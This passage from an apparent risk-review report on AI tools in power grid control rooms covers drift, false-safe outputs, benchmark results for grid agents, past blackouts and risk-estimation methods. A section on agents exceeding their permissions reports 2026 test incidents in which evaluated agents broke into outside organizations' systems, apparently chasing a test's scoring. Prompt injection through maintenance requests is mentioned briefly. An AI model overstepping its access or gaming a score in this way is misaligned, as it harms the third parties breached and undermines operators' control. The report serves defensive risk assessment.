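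### Drift

A model can also become inaccurate because the grid changes, a problem known as drift. As households install solar panels, for example, they take less power from the grid at midday, and a model trained on earlier years forecasts too much demand on sunny days. Drift resembles extrapolation, but it can happen in ordinary weather. It usually builds up slowly, but the lockdowns of spring 2020 changed people's routines within days and made demand forecasts based on earlier patterns less accurate.

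The warning sign of drift in a forecasting tool is a run of errors in the same direction. Forecasting staff will be the first to see it if they still compare each forecast with actual demand. Drift is harder to detect in a tool that recommends actions, because nobody observes what would have happened after a different action.

A supplier can cause a similar problem by changing the model while the grid stays the same. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a system of language-model agents for relieving problems on the grid and reports that the system's performance varied significantly with the language model it used. A company that tested such a tool with one model can't assume the results still hold after the supplier switches to another, even if the screen looks identical.

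### False statements by language models

Language models produce plausible text, with no guarantee that it is true. Suppose an operator asks an assistant how much power a line can carry in an emergency. The assistant gives last year's figure and cites a real procedure, but the current edition sets a lower limit. The citation makes the answer look more reliable, and the operator will find the error only by opening the current edition.

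A claim that the grid is secure, with no simulation to support it, is a more useful warning sign than an answer that changes when the operator repeats the question. Answers can change because developers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA notes. Consistent answers prove little, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false-safe" for an unsupported conclusion that an unsafe situation is secure. Such a conclusion gives the operator little reason to look further. False alarms are easier to notice, although CISA warns that they distract operators and can cause unnecessary shutdowns. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. This guidance does not rule out a tool that looks up a procedure, but in an emergency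 a wrong procedure can determine a safety decision.

### Manipulated data and compromised suppliers

An attacker can mislead an AI system by changing the readings it receives or by altering its training data so that it learns something false. Altered training data may be harder to find, because the effect might appear only in rare situations. An attacker can also put instructions in text that a language model is only meant to read, and the model may follow them. A tool that reviews maintenance requests is exposed to this attack because people outside the control room write the requests.

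Security staff may detect the intrusion itself. If they don't, the operator's best chance of noticing is when sensor readings disagree with an independent source, such as a field crew or the neighboring company's meter at the other end of a line. The operator may at first blame a faulty sensor, which is much more common.

An attacker who gets into a supplier's systems can reach many customers through an update they all trust. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had done this with conventional software by hiding malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network management tools. Thousands of organizations had installed the updates. A compromised AI model could be harder to recognize than malicious code, because its only effect might be slightly worse advice. Warning signs would include a change in the pattern of recommendations after an update and an unexpected connection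 to an outside computer.

Some utilities may not know that their equipment contains AI. According to CISA, suppliers have begun to build AI, including models that predict how grid frequency will behave, into industrial devices, some of which may need an internet connection to work. The inventory of decisions should therefore cover equipment that nobody bought as an AI product.

### One fault at many companies

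The N-1 rule covers single failures but offers much less protection against common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several safeguards or sites fail at once.

At −15°C the invented company is 400 megawatts short after using its reserve. It would normally try to buy power from a neighbor, but a neighbor that is also short would have none to sell. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of exhausting its reserve through a bad forecast on the coldest day of the winter. The chance that both run short is 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01) if their errors are independent, but it could be close to 1 in 100 if both use the same model and weather data.

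Companies can share a weakness in several ways. If they use the same model, they may all underestimate demand in the same freeze. If they use different models with the same weather service, a bad temperature forecast can make all their demand forecasts wrong, even though the different software makes them look independent. An outage of a shared cloud service is easier to notice because the tools stop working, but every control room then needs its fallback at the same time.

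A conventional software failure gives some idea of the possible scale of an AI failure. In July 2024, with no attacker involved, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes disrupted airlines and hospitals in many countries.

Shared AI might also make companies act at the same time. If the same software advised many battery owners to charge in the same cheap hour, their combined demand could create a problem that none of them would have caused alone. CISA warns more generally that AI can link actions more tightly, which raises the risk of cascading failure. For grids, this risk is still mostly theoretical.

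Sharing a model also has benefits. A supplier with many customers can train its model on freezes from several regions, and can correct an error everywhere after one company finds it. A shared model may therefore make fewer mistakes on most days but still increase the chance that everyone is wrong on the same day. A single utility can't easily judge this trade-off, because it may not know what its neighbors use. A reliability coordinator could notice several companies' forecasts erring in the same direction, and a regulator could ask each company who its suppliers are.

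Common-cause failure can also occur within one company. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) showed in simulations that an AI agent and the safety check on its actions can both be wrong if they rely on the same data, even when the error in the company's records is accidental.

### Tests on simulated grids

Researchers have tested AI on grid control mostly in simulation, where a blackout harms no one. In the tasks that Marchesini and colleagues designed, a program controls a grid for a simulated month in five-minute steps. The run ends early if demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes disconnected.

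On a small grid with 14 substations, the best program kept the power on for an average of 99% of the month. On grids with 36 and 118 substations, the best averages were between 19% and 29%, or roughly six to nine days. These results depended on rules people had written, such as taking no action while every line is below 95% of its capacity. Without such rules, the best result on the small grid was 74%.

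The researchers also trained a version with explicit safety limits and penalized it for exceeding them. It controlled even the small grid poorly and overloaded lines more severely than the versions without the limits. The researchers suspect that the extra requirements made the task too hard to learn. The test used standard learning methods and limited computing time, so a specialized system might do much better. But real transmission grids can have hundreds or thousands of substations, and a company can't assume that success on a small simulated grid will carry over.

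Language-model agents have had more varied results in tests. Mylonas and colleagues asked agents to find the most dangerous pairs of line or transformer outages on a simulated grid. There were 1,035 possible pairs, and an agent could check 80 before reporting the 20 worst. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found an average of 30% of the true worst 20, with large differences between versions of the task. Random checking found 8%, and a simple rule that started with the most heavily loaded equipment found 52%.

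GPT-5.5 checked every case it reported, so each entry had evidence behind it, but its reports missed an average of 14 of the 20 worst cases. An operator who took such a list as complete would wrongly assume the missing cases were safe. Command-R found some severe cases but submitted a report in only one of its eight runs. None of the language models tried to reduce the danger through redispatch, although the tool was available. The test used a simplified grid that ignored voltage, and newer models may search better.

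*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico et al., 2026) tested seven models on cases where power-flow software could not find a workable solution because part of the grid lacked reactive power. The models could adjust generator voltages, switch equipment in and out, and change transformer settings. On a grid with 89 connection points, three of the strongest models solved between 48% and 83% of the 46 cases when they had to propose all their actions in advance. All three solved every case when they could try actions in a simulator and see the results.

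A language model and conventional software achieved those perfect scores together. One of the software tools tried up to 12 possible actions and ranked them by how much they helped, so an agent could often choose the top one. Every case also had a known solution of no more than ten steps, and an agent could succeed without bringing all voltages back into their normal range. In a real emergency, cutting off customers may be the only remedy. The agents did not have this option, so the test couldn't show whether they would recognize when it was necessary.

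More agents did not necessarily give better results. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 63% of the cases alone but only 15% with the work divided among three copies, largely because it often failed to issue its final instruction in the required form. This drop is large, but small differences between scores mean little because each combination of model, setup and case was run only once.

*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested each model ten times. The agents had to rank ten short circuits by danger, simulate the worst three and compare remedies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 succeeded every time, two Claude models nine times and a smaller Claude model seven times. A small open model never succeeded. The two small models failed mainly because they had trouble operating the simulation program, not because they misjudged which faults were severe.

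This kind of failure is relatively safe if the agent stops and reports an error, because the operator then knows there is no answer. The successful runs contained less obvious errors. For one fault, the voltage fell to about 66% of normal, but all five successful models reported a smaller dip, with typical figures from 68% to 72%. The errors didn't affect the ranking, and the pattern did not appear for another fault. Still, the models came from three companies and used the same simulator and stored cases, so asking a second model would not have exposed the mistake.

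Agents have also done very well on simple tasks. *AgentiGrid* (2026) reports correct commands and results in all 120 sessions with four language models, on a simulation task that it describes as relatively simple. *PowerBench* (2026) found that leading models did reasonably well on tasks about a single device but struggled with wider analysis. The tests differ too much for a firm comparison, but they suggest that agents are more dependable when a simulator can confirm the answer than when they have to decide which of many dangers to look for, as operators do in a storm.

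### Agents that go beyond their permissions

In 2026, AI agents accessed other organizations' computer systems without authorization. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly, Anadolu Agency reported.

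METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. This resembles a badly specified goal, since a high score was a poor substitute for what the testers wanted.

These incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, not in grid operation, and a maintenance tool would have no reason to hack anything. But the developers knew their models better than any utility could, and still failed to keep them within the intended limits. A utility therefore can't treat an instruction such as "only make recommendations" as a technical barrier.

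The permissions that matter for a risk review are the ones an agent actually has: the accounts it can use, the networks it can reach and the equipment that accepts its commands. An agent that reports on tomorrow's maintenance needs to read the maintenance requests, but it doesn't need access to circuit breakers. If it has that access anyway, the description "human in the loop" is true only until the agent uses the access. Likewise, the invented company's system counts as advisory only if it can't carry out its own recommendations.

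### Where these failures have appeared

Most of the failures seen in operation involved conventional software or happened outside the power sector. The lack of reported AI failures in control rooms is weak evidence that the tools are safe, because few companies let AI influence real-time decisions and most have no duty to publish its mistakes.

| Failure | Seen in operation | Shown in tests | Only argued for |
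|---|---|---|---|
| Biased or incomplete data | Pricing errors in Texas, from bad data in conventional software | None described above | Fewer inspections where a model has few fault records |
| Extrapolation | Texas demand above the planners' extreme case in 2021 | Learned controllers weak on unfamiliar grids | AI forecast that exhausts the reserve in a freeze |
| Badly specified goal | Agents apparently pursuing a test's scoring method in 2026 | Same incident, which began in a test | Control-room tool that trades reliability for cost |
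| Drift | Less accurate demand forecasts in the 2020 lockdowns | Performance that varied with the underlying language model | Gradual decline in a tool that recommends actions |
| False or unsupported statements | Invented facts from chatbots in general use | Agents' lists that missed most of the worst outages | Operator who acts on a false line limit |
| Manipulated data | None described above | Agent and safety check misled by the same data | Attack on a control-room AI tool |
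| Compromised supplier | SolarWinds, with conventional software | None described above | Altered AI model that gives worse advice |
| Common-cause failure | CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 | Agent and safety check wrong together | Neighboring companies short of power on the same day |
| Agents beyond their permissions | Break-ins at outside organizations in 2026 | Same incidents, which began in tests | Unauthorized action on grid equipment |

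## What past blackouts show about failures in the control room

Official investigators produced detailed reconstructions of the blackouts of August 2003 in North America, September 2011 in the US Southwest, and April 2025 in Spain and Portugal. AI did not cause these blackouts, but the reconstructions make them useful for a review of AI. The 2003 record includes what operators said on the phone, when they understood that something was wrong, and what they could still have done about it.

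### Ohio, August 14, 2003

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that the blackout cut off 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight US states and Ontario. The blackout began in northern Ohio, in the area of the utility FirstEnergy.

Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. No more alarms appeared, and nothing warned the operators of the failure. Readings from the grid kept arriving, and the operators could have searched through the screens by hand if they had known about the failure, but they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well.

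When the main server failed at 14:41, its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alerted the IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. They saw all the expected programs running and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen.

At 12:15, the state estimator at FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), produced a bad result because its network model included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected this by 13:07 but forgot to turn the automatic five-minute runs back on before going to lunch. When staff discovered the mistake at about 14:40, the estimator failed again because the model did not reflect the outage of another line. A MISO operator wrongly insisted that this line was in service until a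 phone call to PJM established that it was out. MISO did not have a working contingency analysis again until 15:41.

Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major lines supplying the Cleveland area touched overgrown trees and disconnected, though none was carrying more than its emergency limit. After the first line disconnected, the grid was no longer certain to survive the failure of one more component. FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to correct this, but its operators did not know the line was out.

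Other people noticed signs of trouble. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighboring utility, called at 14:32 about a shared line that had briefly tripped, and again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarm and so saw no problem. The Perry nuclear plant called three times in the ten minutes after 15:35 about voltage spikes. One operator guessed that the trouble was on somebody else's system, adding "I'm not showing anything". At 15:42 a colleague told the IT staff that the computers did not seem to be updating, and by about 15:45 the shift supervisor was telling his manager that they seemed to be losing the system.

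Human judgment could have prevented the wider blackout until just before 16:05:57, when an overloaded line called Sammis-Star disconnected. The investigators calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total demand that afternoon, could have averted it. Their modeling suggests that cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts before 15:41 would also have kept Sammis-Star in service. After the line disconnected, no one could stop the cascade, and more than 500 generating units shut down within about seven minutes.

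FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to disconnect customers, and NERC's policies made it their responsibility, but they lacked the information to know it was necessary. They also had few breakers that could disconnect customers by remote control, so even a prompt decision might have taken a while to carry out. MISO was in a weaker position because, according to the investigators, it had a limited view of FirstEnergy's grid and no clear responsibility or authority to act. Operators at both organizations had NERC certificates but little training for an emergency like this one.

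### The US Southwest, September 8, 2011

The 2011 blackout happened much faster. The *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012) describes an 11-minute disturbance that left about 2.7 million customers without power in Arizona, Southern California and the Mexican state of Baja California. Because a customer is usually a whole household or business, the number of people affected was higher, at 7 million according to KESQ's *Feds cite poor planning for 2011 blackout* (2012). NERC's *September 2011 Southwest Blackout Event* reports that all of San Diego lost power and that sewage spills closed beaches.

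*September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout* (Mirheydar, 2012) traces the blackout to a single high-voltage line that tripped during maintenance work. The power moved onto smaller lines, which overloaded, and voltages fell. Lines and generators disconnected one after another. Automatic schemes cut off customers and separated parts of the grid, and San Diego was isolated from the rest of the grid by about 15:38, according to NERC (2012).

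Grid companies are supposed to be ready for the loss of any one line. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Release Report on the September 2011 Blackout* (2012) lists the official findings on why the companies involved were not. Their next-day studies used outdated models of neighboring networks, and their operators could not see those networks in real time. The companies had also failed to set valid operating limits and had underestimated how much lower-voltage equipment could affect the whole grid.

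Troutman Energy Report also gives an early figure of 4,300 megawatts of lost demand. This is probably too low for the whole region, because the same announcement counted only a little over one million customers.

The last good opportunity for human judgment came before the line tripped. A correct study the day before, or an accurate view of the neighboring networks that afternoon, could have shown that losing the line was dangerous while there was still time to change which plants were running. After the line tripped, operators had at most 11 minutes to make the grid secure again, rather than the usual 30, and probably less, since some customers lost power earlier than others. In that time, someone would have had to notice overloads on another company's equipment, find a remedy and persuade that company to use it.

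An AI tool that reviews maintenance requests could repeat the planners' mistake. If its model of the neighboring grid is out of date, it can check every request correctly against that model and still approve a dangerous one.

### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal, home to more than 50 million people, at 12:33. Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, summarizes the final report of a panel of 49 experts in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), which describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years.

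The blackout in Spain was the first caused by excessive voltage. A lightly loaded power line produces reactive power, which raises voltage. Generators that detect excessive voltage disconnect to protect themselves. Many of the generators in Spain had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the final stage of the cascade. At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada. Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, followed within a second by 928 megawatts across five provinces. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened. Digital Substation gives about 90 seconds for the whole cascade, presumably measured from an earlier starting point.

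Voltages had begun to vary significantly at 10:30. In the last half-hour before the blackout, power and voltage oscillated twice, and operators used an agreed procedure to calm the swings. This worked, but it also reduced the flow on some lines, which raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range. During the swings, operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was then too low. Staff had to switch these back on manually. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use, and the panel found that operators could not have connected the rest in time.

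The last moment when a person could have changed the outcome is harder to identify here. Switching on more reactors a few minutes earlier might have helped, but the voltage was still within its limits then. A better opportunity came the night before, when a generator became unavailable and nobody arranged a replacement. According to a review by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), fewer plants were scheduled to control voltage the next day than on any earlier day that year or any day since. But nobody has shown that one more plant would have prevented the blackout.

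Operators also lacked control over much of the equipment. Spain's wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and Bialek (2026) notes that conventional plants faced no penalty for providing too little voltage support. Since the blackout, the grid company has begun authorizing renewable plants to control voltage. Many small solar installations, such as those on houses, disconnected as the voltage rose, but the panel lacked data and could only estimate how many.

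Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid company, reads the report as clearing it, and stresses that its analyses before the blackout had shown the system meeting every security criterion (Red Eléctrica, 2026). But the panel states that its report does not assign responsibility to anyone, so the report does not clear the company either. If the company is right about its analyses, that is a warning for anyone reviewing an AI tool, because software that tested the plan for April 28 against the same criteria would have approved it.

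### Would anyone notice a silent failure?

FirstEnergy's alarms were out for almost an hour and a half before an operator told the IT staff that something was wrong. A failure of the invented grid company's AI system could also go unnoticed, because in calm weather the system makes a recommendation only every 24 minutes on average. If recommendations arrive at random, a working system will go at least 88 minutes without one at some point in about half of all calm shifts. An operator could not tell such a gap from a breakdown. In a storm, with 25 recommendations an hour, even 15 minutes without one would be suspicious.

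A reviewer should therefore ask what, apart from the AI system itself, would alert staff that it had stopped. The reviewer can also ask when the system last failed and how the staff found out. If they found out because an operator happened to complain, the company is no better protected than FirstEnergy was.

A failure may be harder to notice when the system keeps running on old data. When FirstEnergy's servers failed, paper charts in the control room continued to scroll, but the pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading. There is no sign that any operator reported this. An AI system given outdated readings might produce fluent recommendations for grid conditions that have since changed, so the time of the latest reading should appear next to each recommendation.

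The company also needs to know whether it can restart the system during an emergency. At FirstEnergy, only a complete restart of the control software would have restored the alarms. Operators decided against it that afternoon because they would have lost more of their tools during the restart.

### Who can see across company boundaries?

In the 2003 blackout, neighboring operators noticed the trouble on FirstEnergy's network before FirstEnergy did. In the 2011 blackout, the companies involved could not see enough of one another's networks. An AI system may have either problem, so a reviewer should find out which neighboring equipment its model includes, how quickly it receives data showing that a line there has failed, and whether the neighboring operators use the same limits.

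The limits set for a power line are easy to overlook. FirstEnergy believed that the Sammis-Star line could carry 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a measure that combines ordinary and reactive power) in an emergency, while MISO, PJM and AEP used a limit of 1,076. At 15:56, ten minutes before the line disconnected, PJM called FirstEnergy to warn that the line was above its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy could not confirm this. Two AI systems using those different limits could give opposite advice about the line even if neither model was faulty.

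Operators also need a rule for what to do when a phone call contradicts the screen. FirstEnergy's operators received several warnings from people with independent information, but gave more weight to the absence of an alarm. This resembles the errors of omission in Skitka's experiments. A company could require its operators to check the raw readings whenever a neighboring utility or power plant reports something that the AI system does not show.

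### How many minutes does a person have?

The table compares the three blackouts with the four minutes an operator at the invented company needs to check one recommendation. It assumes that the operator does nothing else.

| Period | Length | Four-minute checks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2003, from loss of the first major Cleveland-area line to loss of Sammis-Star | 60 minutes | 15 |
| 2003, from about 15:45, when operators saw they were in trouble, to loss of Sammis-Star | 21 minutes | 5 |
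| 2011, whole disturbance | 11 minutes | 2 |
| 2025, from the 355-megawatt loss to separation from France and Morocco | 24 seconds | None |

The two rows for 2003 differ by almost 40 minutes, all of it lost because operators did not know what was happening. An AI system that pointed out the first failed line would have been very valuable, even if it recommended nothing.

After checking, operators also need time to agree on an action and carry it out. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to arrange 350 megawatts of relief for an overloaded line. PJM's staff wanted to know why the request was so large, and such arrangements usually took 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect. The line failed six minutes after the request, though the investigators found that the relief would barely have helped anyway. A reviewer should add this time to the time needed for checking, and compare the total with the fastest failure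 that the company considers credible. If the total is longer, the operator's approval does not protect against that failure.

### Can the grid come back without the tool?

After a total blackout, staff start a few power plants that need no outside electricity, energize the lines around them, and reconnect customers in small steps so that demand does not exceed supply. They then join these separately powered areas, called islands. Spain had eight islands running by 15:30, after some failed early attempts, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00 the next morning. In 2003, parts of the United States had no power for four days.

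An AI system trained on normal operation would have to extrapolate during restoration, because the network is in pieces and the power flows are unlike any in its training data. It may not be running if it depends on an outside data center or a communication link that has lost power. After the Iberian blackout, NESO, which operates Great Britain's grid, pointed to the need for resilient communications between control centers. A reviewer should ask whether the people on shift have ever rehearsed a restoration with the AI system switched off, and whether the maps, limits and phone numbers they would need are also stored outside it.

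### When people are too slow

In Spain, no one could have made a useful judgment in the last 24 seconds. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said that switching the reactors manually was too slow for the speed of events, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists a lack of automation among the causes. Reactors that switched automatically, or more generators that adjusted to voltage automatically, might have stopped the voltage rise early. In Ohio, too, the investigators thought automatic cuts could have worked as well as manual ones. A reviewer who assumes that transferring control from people to machines always adds risk would misjudge these cases.

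None of these remedies needs AI, though. They are fixed devices of the kind grids have used for decades, and they can also do harm. In 2003, many relays mistook heavy flows for short circuits and disconnected lines that had no fault, which spread the blackout faster. In 2011, the companies had not studied how their automatic schemes would work together. In 2025, automatic cuts to demand operated in both Spain and Portugal but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines and tends to raise the voltage further. Disconnecting customers might have stopped the 2003 blackout in Ohio but would probably have made things worse in Spain. An operator or a model that had learned from earlier blackouts would have had no example of this.

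The evidence is also biased, because investigators write long reports when operators fail, but hardly anyone records the times an operator resolved a problem by making a phone call and moving some generation. A reviewer can use the three blackouts to decide what to ask about an AI system, but not to determine whether it would make more or fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

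## Estimating likelihood and harm

An agency can't determine from past blackouts how often a particular AI system would cause an outage, so it has to estimate the likelihood. In January 2024, the nine US sector risk management agencies sent the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 17 assessments of AI risk, but none measured both how likely a failure was and how much harm it would do.

### What GAO found in the 2024 assessments

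The Government Accountability Office (GAO) drew six activities from federal guidance and checked each assessment for them. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) reports that no assessment completed all six.

| Activity | Fully done | Partly done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the method of assessment | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identifying uses of AI in the sector | 17 | 0 | 0 |
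| Identifying potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluating the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identifying safeguards | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Matching safeguards to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The agencies listed safeguards and uses of AI but rarely connected the two. For example, one assessment described attacks and recommended ways to deal with attackers who use AI, but did not link the recommendations to the attacks. Most of the assessments covered threats, weaknesses and possible effects, but only one gave any estimate of likelihood.

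The full marks for identifying uses are less impressive because GAO accepted potential uses as well as actual ones. The Georgetown researchers who read several of these reports often could not tell the two apart. GAO also checked only whether each element was present, so an agency could have passed on all six with a badly mistaken estimate of probability.

GAO does not say which sector had which gap, but its totals for each sector allow some inferences. In its assessment of the energy sector, the Department of Energy completed three of the six activities, partly completed two and left one undone. None of the sector assessments evaluated the level of risk, so that was the activity the department left undone. It must therefore have matched at least some safeguards to risks, which ten of the other assessments did not do at all.

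The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, rapid changes in AI, and a lack of data on its uses and risks. Dave Hinchman, a director at GAO, said that agencies were "just starting to keep those records", according to MeriTalk. GAO added that DHS's guidance was incomplete. DHS did not ask for the likelihood of each risk, an evaluation of its level, or a match between risks and safeguards in the template it gave the agencies in November 2023.

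The template probably best explains the gaps in the agencies' assessments, because the gaps closely match its omissions. A short deadline alone would more likely have produced different gaps in different sectors. But the missing parts are also the hardest to complete without data, so a better template might only have led agencies to guess. Those guesses would still have been useful if agencies had given their reasons, because later reviewers could have corrected them.

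In August 2024, DHS issued a new template that asked agencies to match safeguards to uses of AI and to express risks as percentages or rankings. GAO found that the template still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. DHS agreed with GAO's recommendation to fill these gaps quickly and share the result with every lead agency, and set a target date of March 31, 2025.

The recommendation is still open. GAO reported that, as of February 2026, DHS expected to finish by March 31, 2027, two years late. DHS said the delay arose because a March 2025 executive order led it to pause work under an earlier memorandum on infrastructure security while the government reviewed its policy. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a July letter to the head of DHS, counts 507 open recommendations and highlights three areas for attention, but does not mention the AI guidance.

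The same executive order called for a National Risk Register within 240 days, or about mid-November 2025. The White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) says the register should quantify "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure. Neither term describes accidental AI failures very well, such as a forecasting model failing in a freeze. The register was still in development in late October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. CISA's new strategy also gives lower priority to approaches that cover all hazards regardless of threat, which could most easily include accidental AI failures.

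A reviewer who borrows GAO's six activities should expand its definition of impact to include the physical and economic effects of an outage. GAO took the definition from information security, where harm comes from someone disclosing, altering or destroying information without authorization, or from losing information or access to a system. That definition leaves out a city blackout caused by an authorized operator who followed bad advice.

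### Methods for tracing failures

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats a risk as a scenario with a likelihood and consequences. Engineers can build the scenarios using several methods, which suit different stages of a review.

A good first step is to make a failure mode table, which lists each part of the system, how it can fail, what would cause the failure, what would happen next and who would notice. One row for the hypothetical grid company would show that the system forecasts too little demand during a freeze because its training data came from mild winters, and that the company then exhausts its reserve. The table works well for sensors, data links and software whose failures engineers can list, but it covers each failure separately, so reviewers can easily miss combinations.

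Many companies also score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and then multiply the scores. This can give the same result for failures that differ greatly in importance. A failure that blacks out a city might score 10 × 2 × 3 and a minor nuisance 2 × 6 × 5, and both come to 60. A reviewer can use the table to find failures but should not rely on the products to rank them.

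An event tree starts with one event, such as a harmful recommendation, and branches according to what happens next. The operator may or may not catch the recommendation, and if the operator misses it, customers may or may not lose power. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of its outcome. A fault tree works backwards from an outcome to the combinations of failures that could produce it. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale use of both in a 1975 study of reactor accidents.

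Event trees suit a review that has a definite sequence of events to quantify. Each probability has to apply to the cases that reach its branch, and reviewers often get this wrong. If operators catch 90% of harmful recommendations in general but hardly any that come from a bad forecast, the 90% figure doesn't apply to the branch for bad forecasts.

Jackson and colleagues argue that these nuclear methods fit AI poorly because they assume that people can identify in advance the ways a system can fail. Language models in particular can fail in ways that hide the error. The paper is mainly about catastrophic misuse and loss of control of very capable AI, so its objection applies less strongly to a tool that only recommends switching and redispatch. Engineers can list the actions such a tool could propose, even if they can't list every reason it might propose the wrong one. An agent with wide access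 to a company's computers is much closer to the systems the paper discusses.

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make errors. In a common version from the nuclear industry, an analyst divides a task into steps, takes a typical error rate for each and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure, training and the quality of the displays. The method works best where people follow a known procedure. The typical rates mostly come from people operating equipment themselves, so an analyst who applies them to someone approving an AI's advice is extrapolating.

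The analyst also has to ask whether one person's mistake makes another's more likely. If two operators each miss half of the harmful recommendations and their mistakes are independent, a quarter of those recommendations will get past both of them, but the share could be as high as half if they rely on the same screen.

In systems-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the reviewer looks for unsafe control actions instead of broken parts. The reviewer diagrams who controls what and what information each controller gets back, then asks when each action would be dangerous. Suppose the invented company's system can recommend opening line A to relieve line B. It might fail to recommend this when line B needs it, or recommend it when doing so would overload a third line. It might also recommend it too late, or too early, before a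 power plant has made a required cut in output. For actions that last, such as redispatch, the reviewer also asks what happens if they stop too soon or continue too long.

This analysis suits systems in which an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. It finds omissions that an event tree misses when the tree starts with a recommendation. In Ohio in 2003, the alarm software issued no alarms, so a tree of harmful alarms would have counted no error. However, the method produces no probabilities and can give a reviewer hundreds of unsafe actions without ranking them by importance. It makes sense to use it first to find the scenarios, then build event trees for those that could do serious harm, with human reliability analysis for the branches where a person has to act.

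### When no failure data exist

A new AI system has no failure data from the control room where it will be used. The reviewer should not take this to mean that failure is unlikely, or leave the likelihood blank as 16 of the 17 assessments did in 2024.

A range shows uncertainty better than a single figure. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M., 2025) proposes that assessors estimate bands of likelihood and severity and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each. For a power grid tool, each band could span a factor of ten. A reviewer might judge that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the tool's recommendations during storms would be harmful, and record that the estimate is based on a simulator trial, two operators' opinions and the performance of an older tool.

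Experts should give these opinions separately before discussing them, because otherwise the group tends to adopt the most senior person's figure. They should include operators who have worked in storms as well as the vendor's engineers. Neither side is neutral, since the vendor wants to sell the tool and operators may fear for their jobs or be tired of the alarms it is meant to reduce. Jackson and colleagues note that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated probabilities, meaning ones where events called 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

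The reviewer can also work backwards from the decision and ask how often operators would have to catch the system's mistakes for the grid to be no worse off than before. If the answer is 20%, people who can't say whether the true rate is 45% or 55% may still be confident that it is above 20%, and sometimes that is enough to make the decision.

If the range of likelihood estimates is too wide to be useful, severity should carry more weight. An agency can reasonably accept not knowing how likely a tool is to waste some fuel, but not how likely one is to black out a city in a freeze. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) read the act as implying that severity should come first. The act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but they found no official method for calculating it. Testing can later replace many of the guessed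 error rates with measured ones.

### One year at the invented company

The hypothetical grid company's AI system makes 30 recommendations per shift in calm weather, or 21,900 a year. We assume the company also has 40 hours of storms a year, during which the system makes 25 recommendations an hour, adding another 1,000. A recommendation is harmful if carrying it out would endanger the grid. All the rates below are illustrative assumptions.

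If *N* is the number of recommendations, *h* the share that are harmful, *k* the share of harmful ones that operators catch, and *q* the share of uncaught ones that cut off customers, then

outages per year = *N* × *h* × (1 − *k*) × *q*.

| | Calm weather | Storms |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations a year (*N*) | 21,900 | 1,000 |
| Share that are harmful (*h*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Harmful recommendations a year | 21.9 | 20 |
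| Share that operators catch (*k*) | 90% | 50% |
| Uncaught errors a year | 2.19 | 10 |
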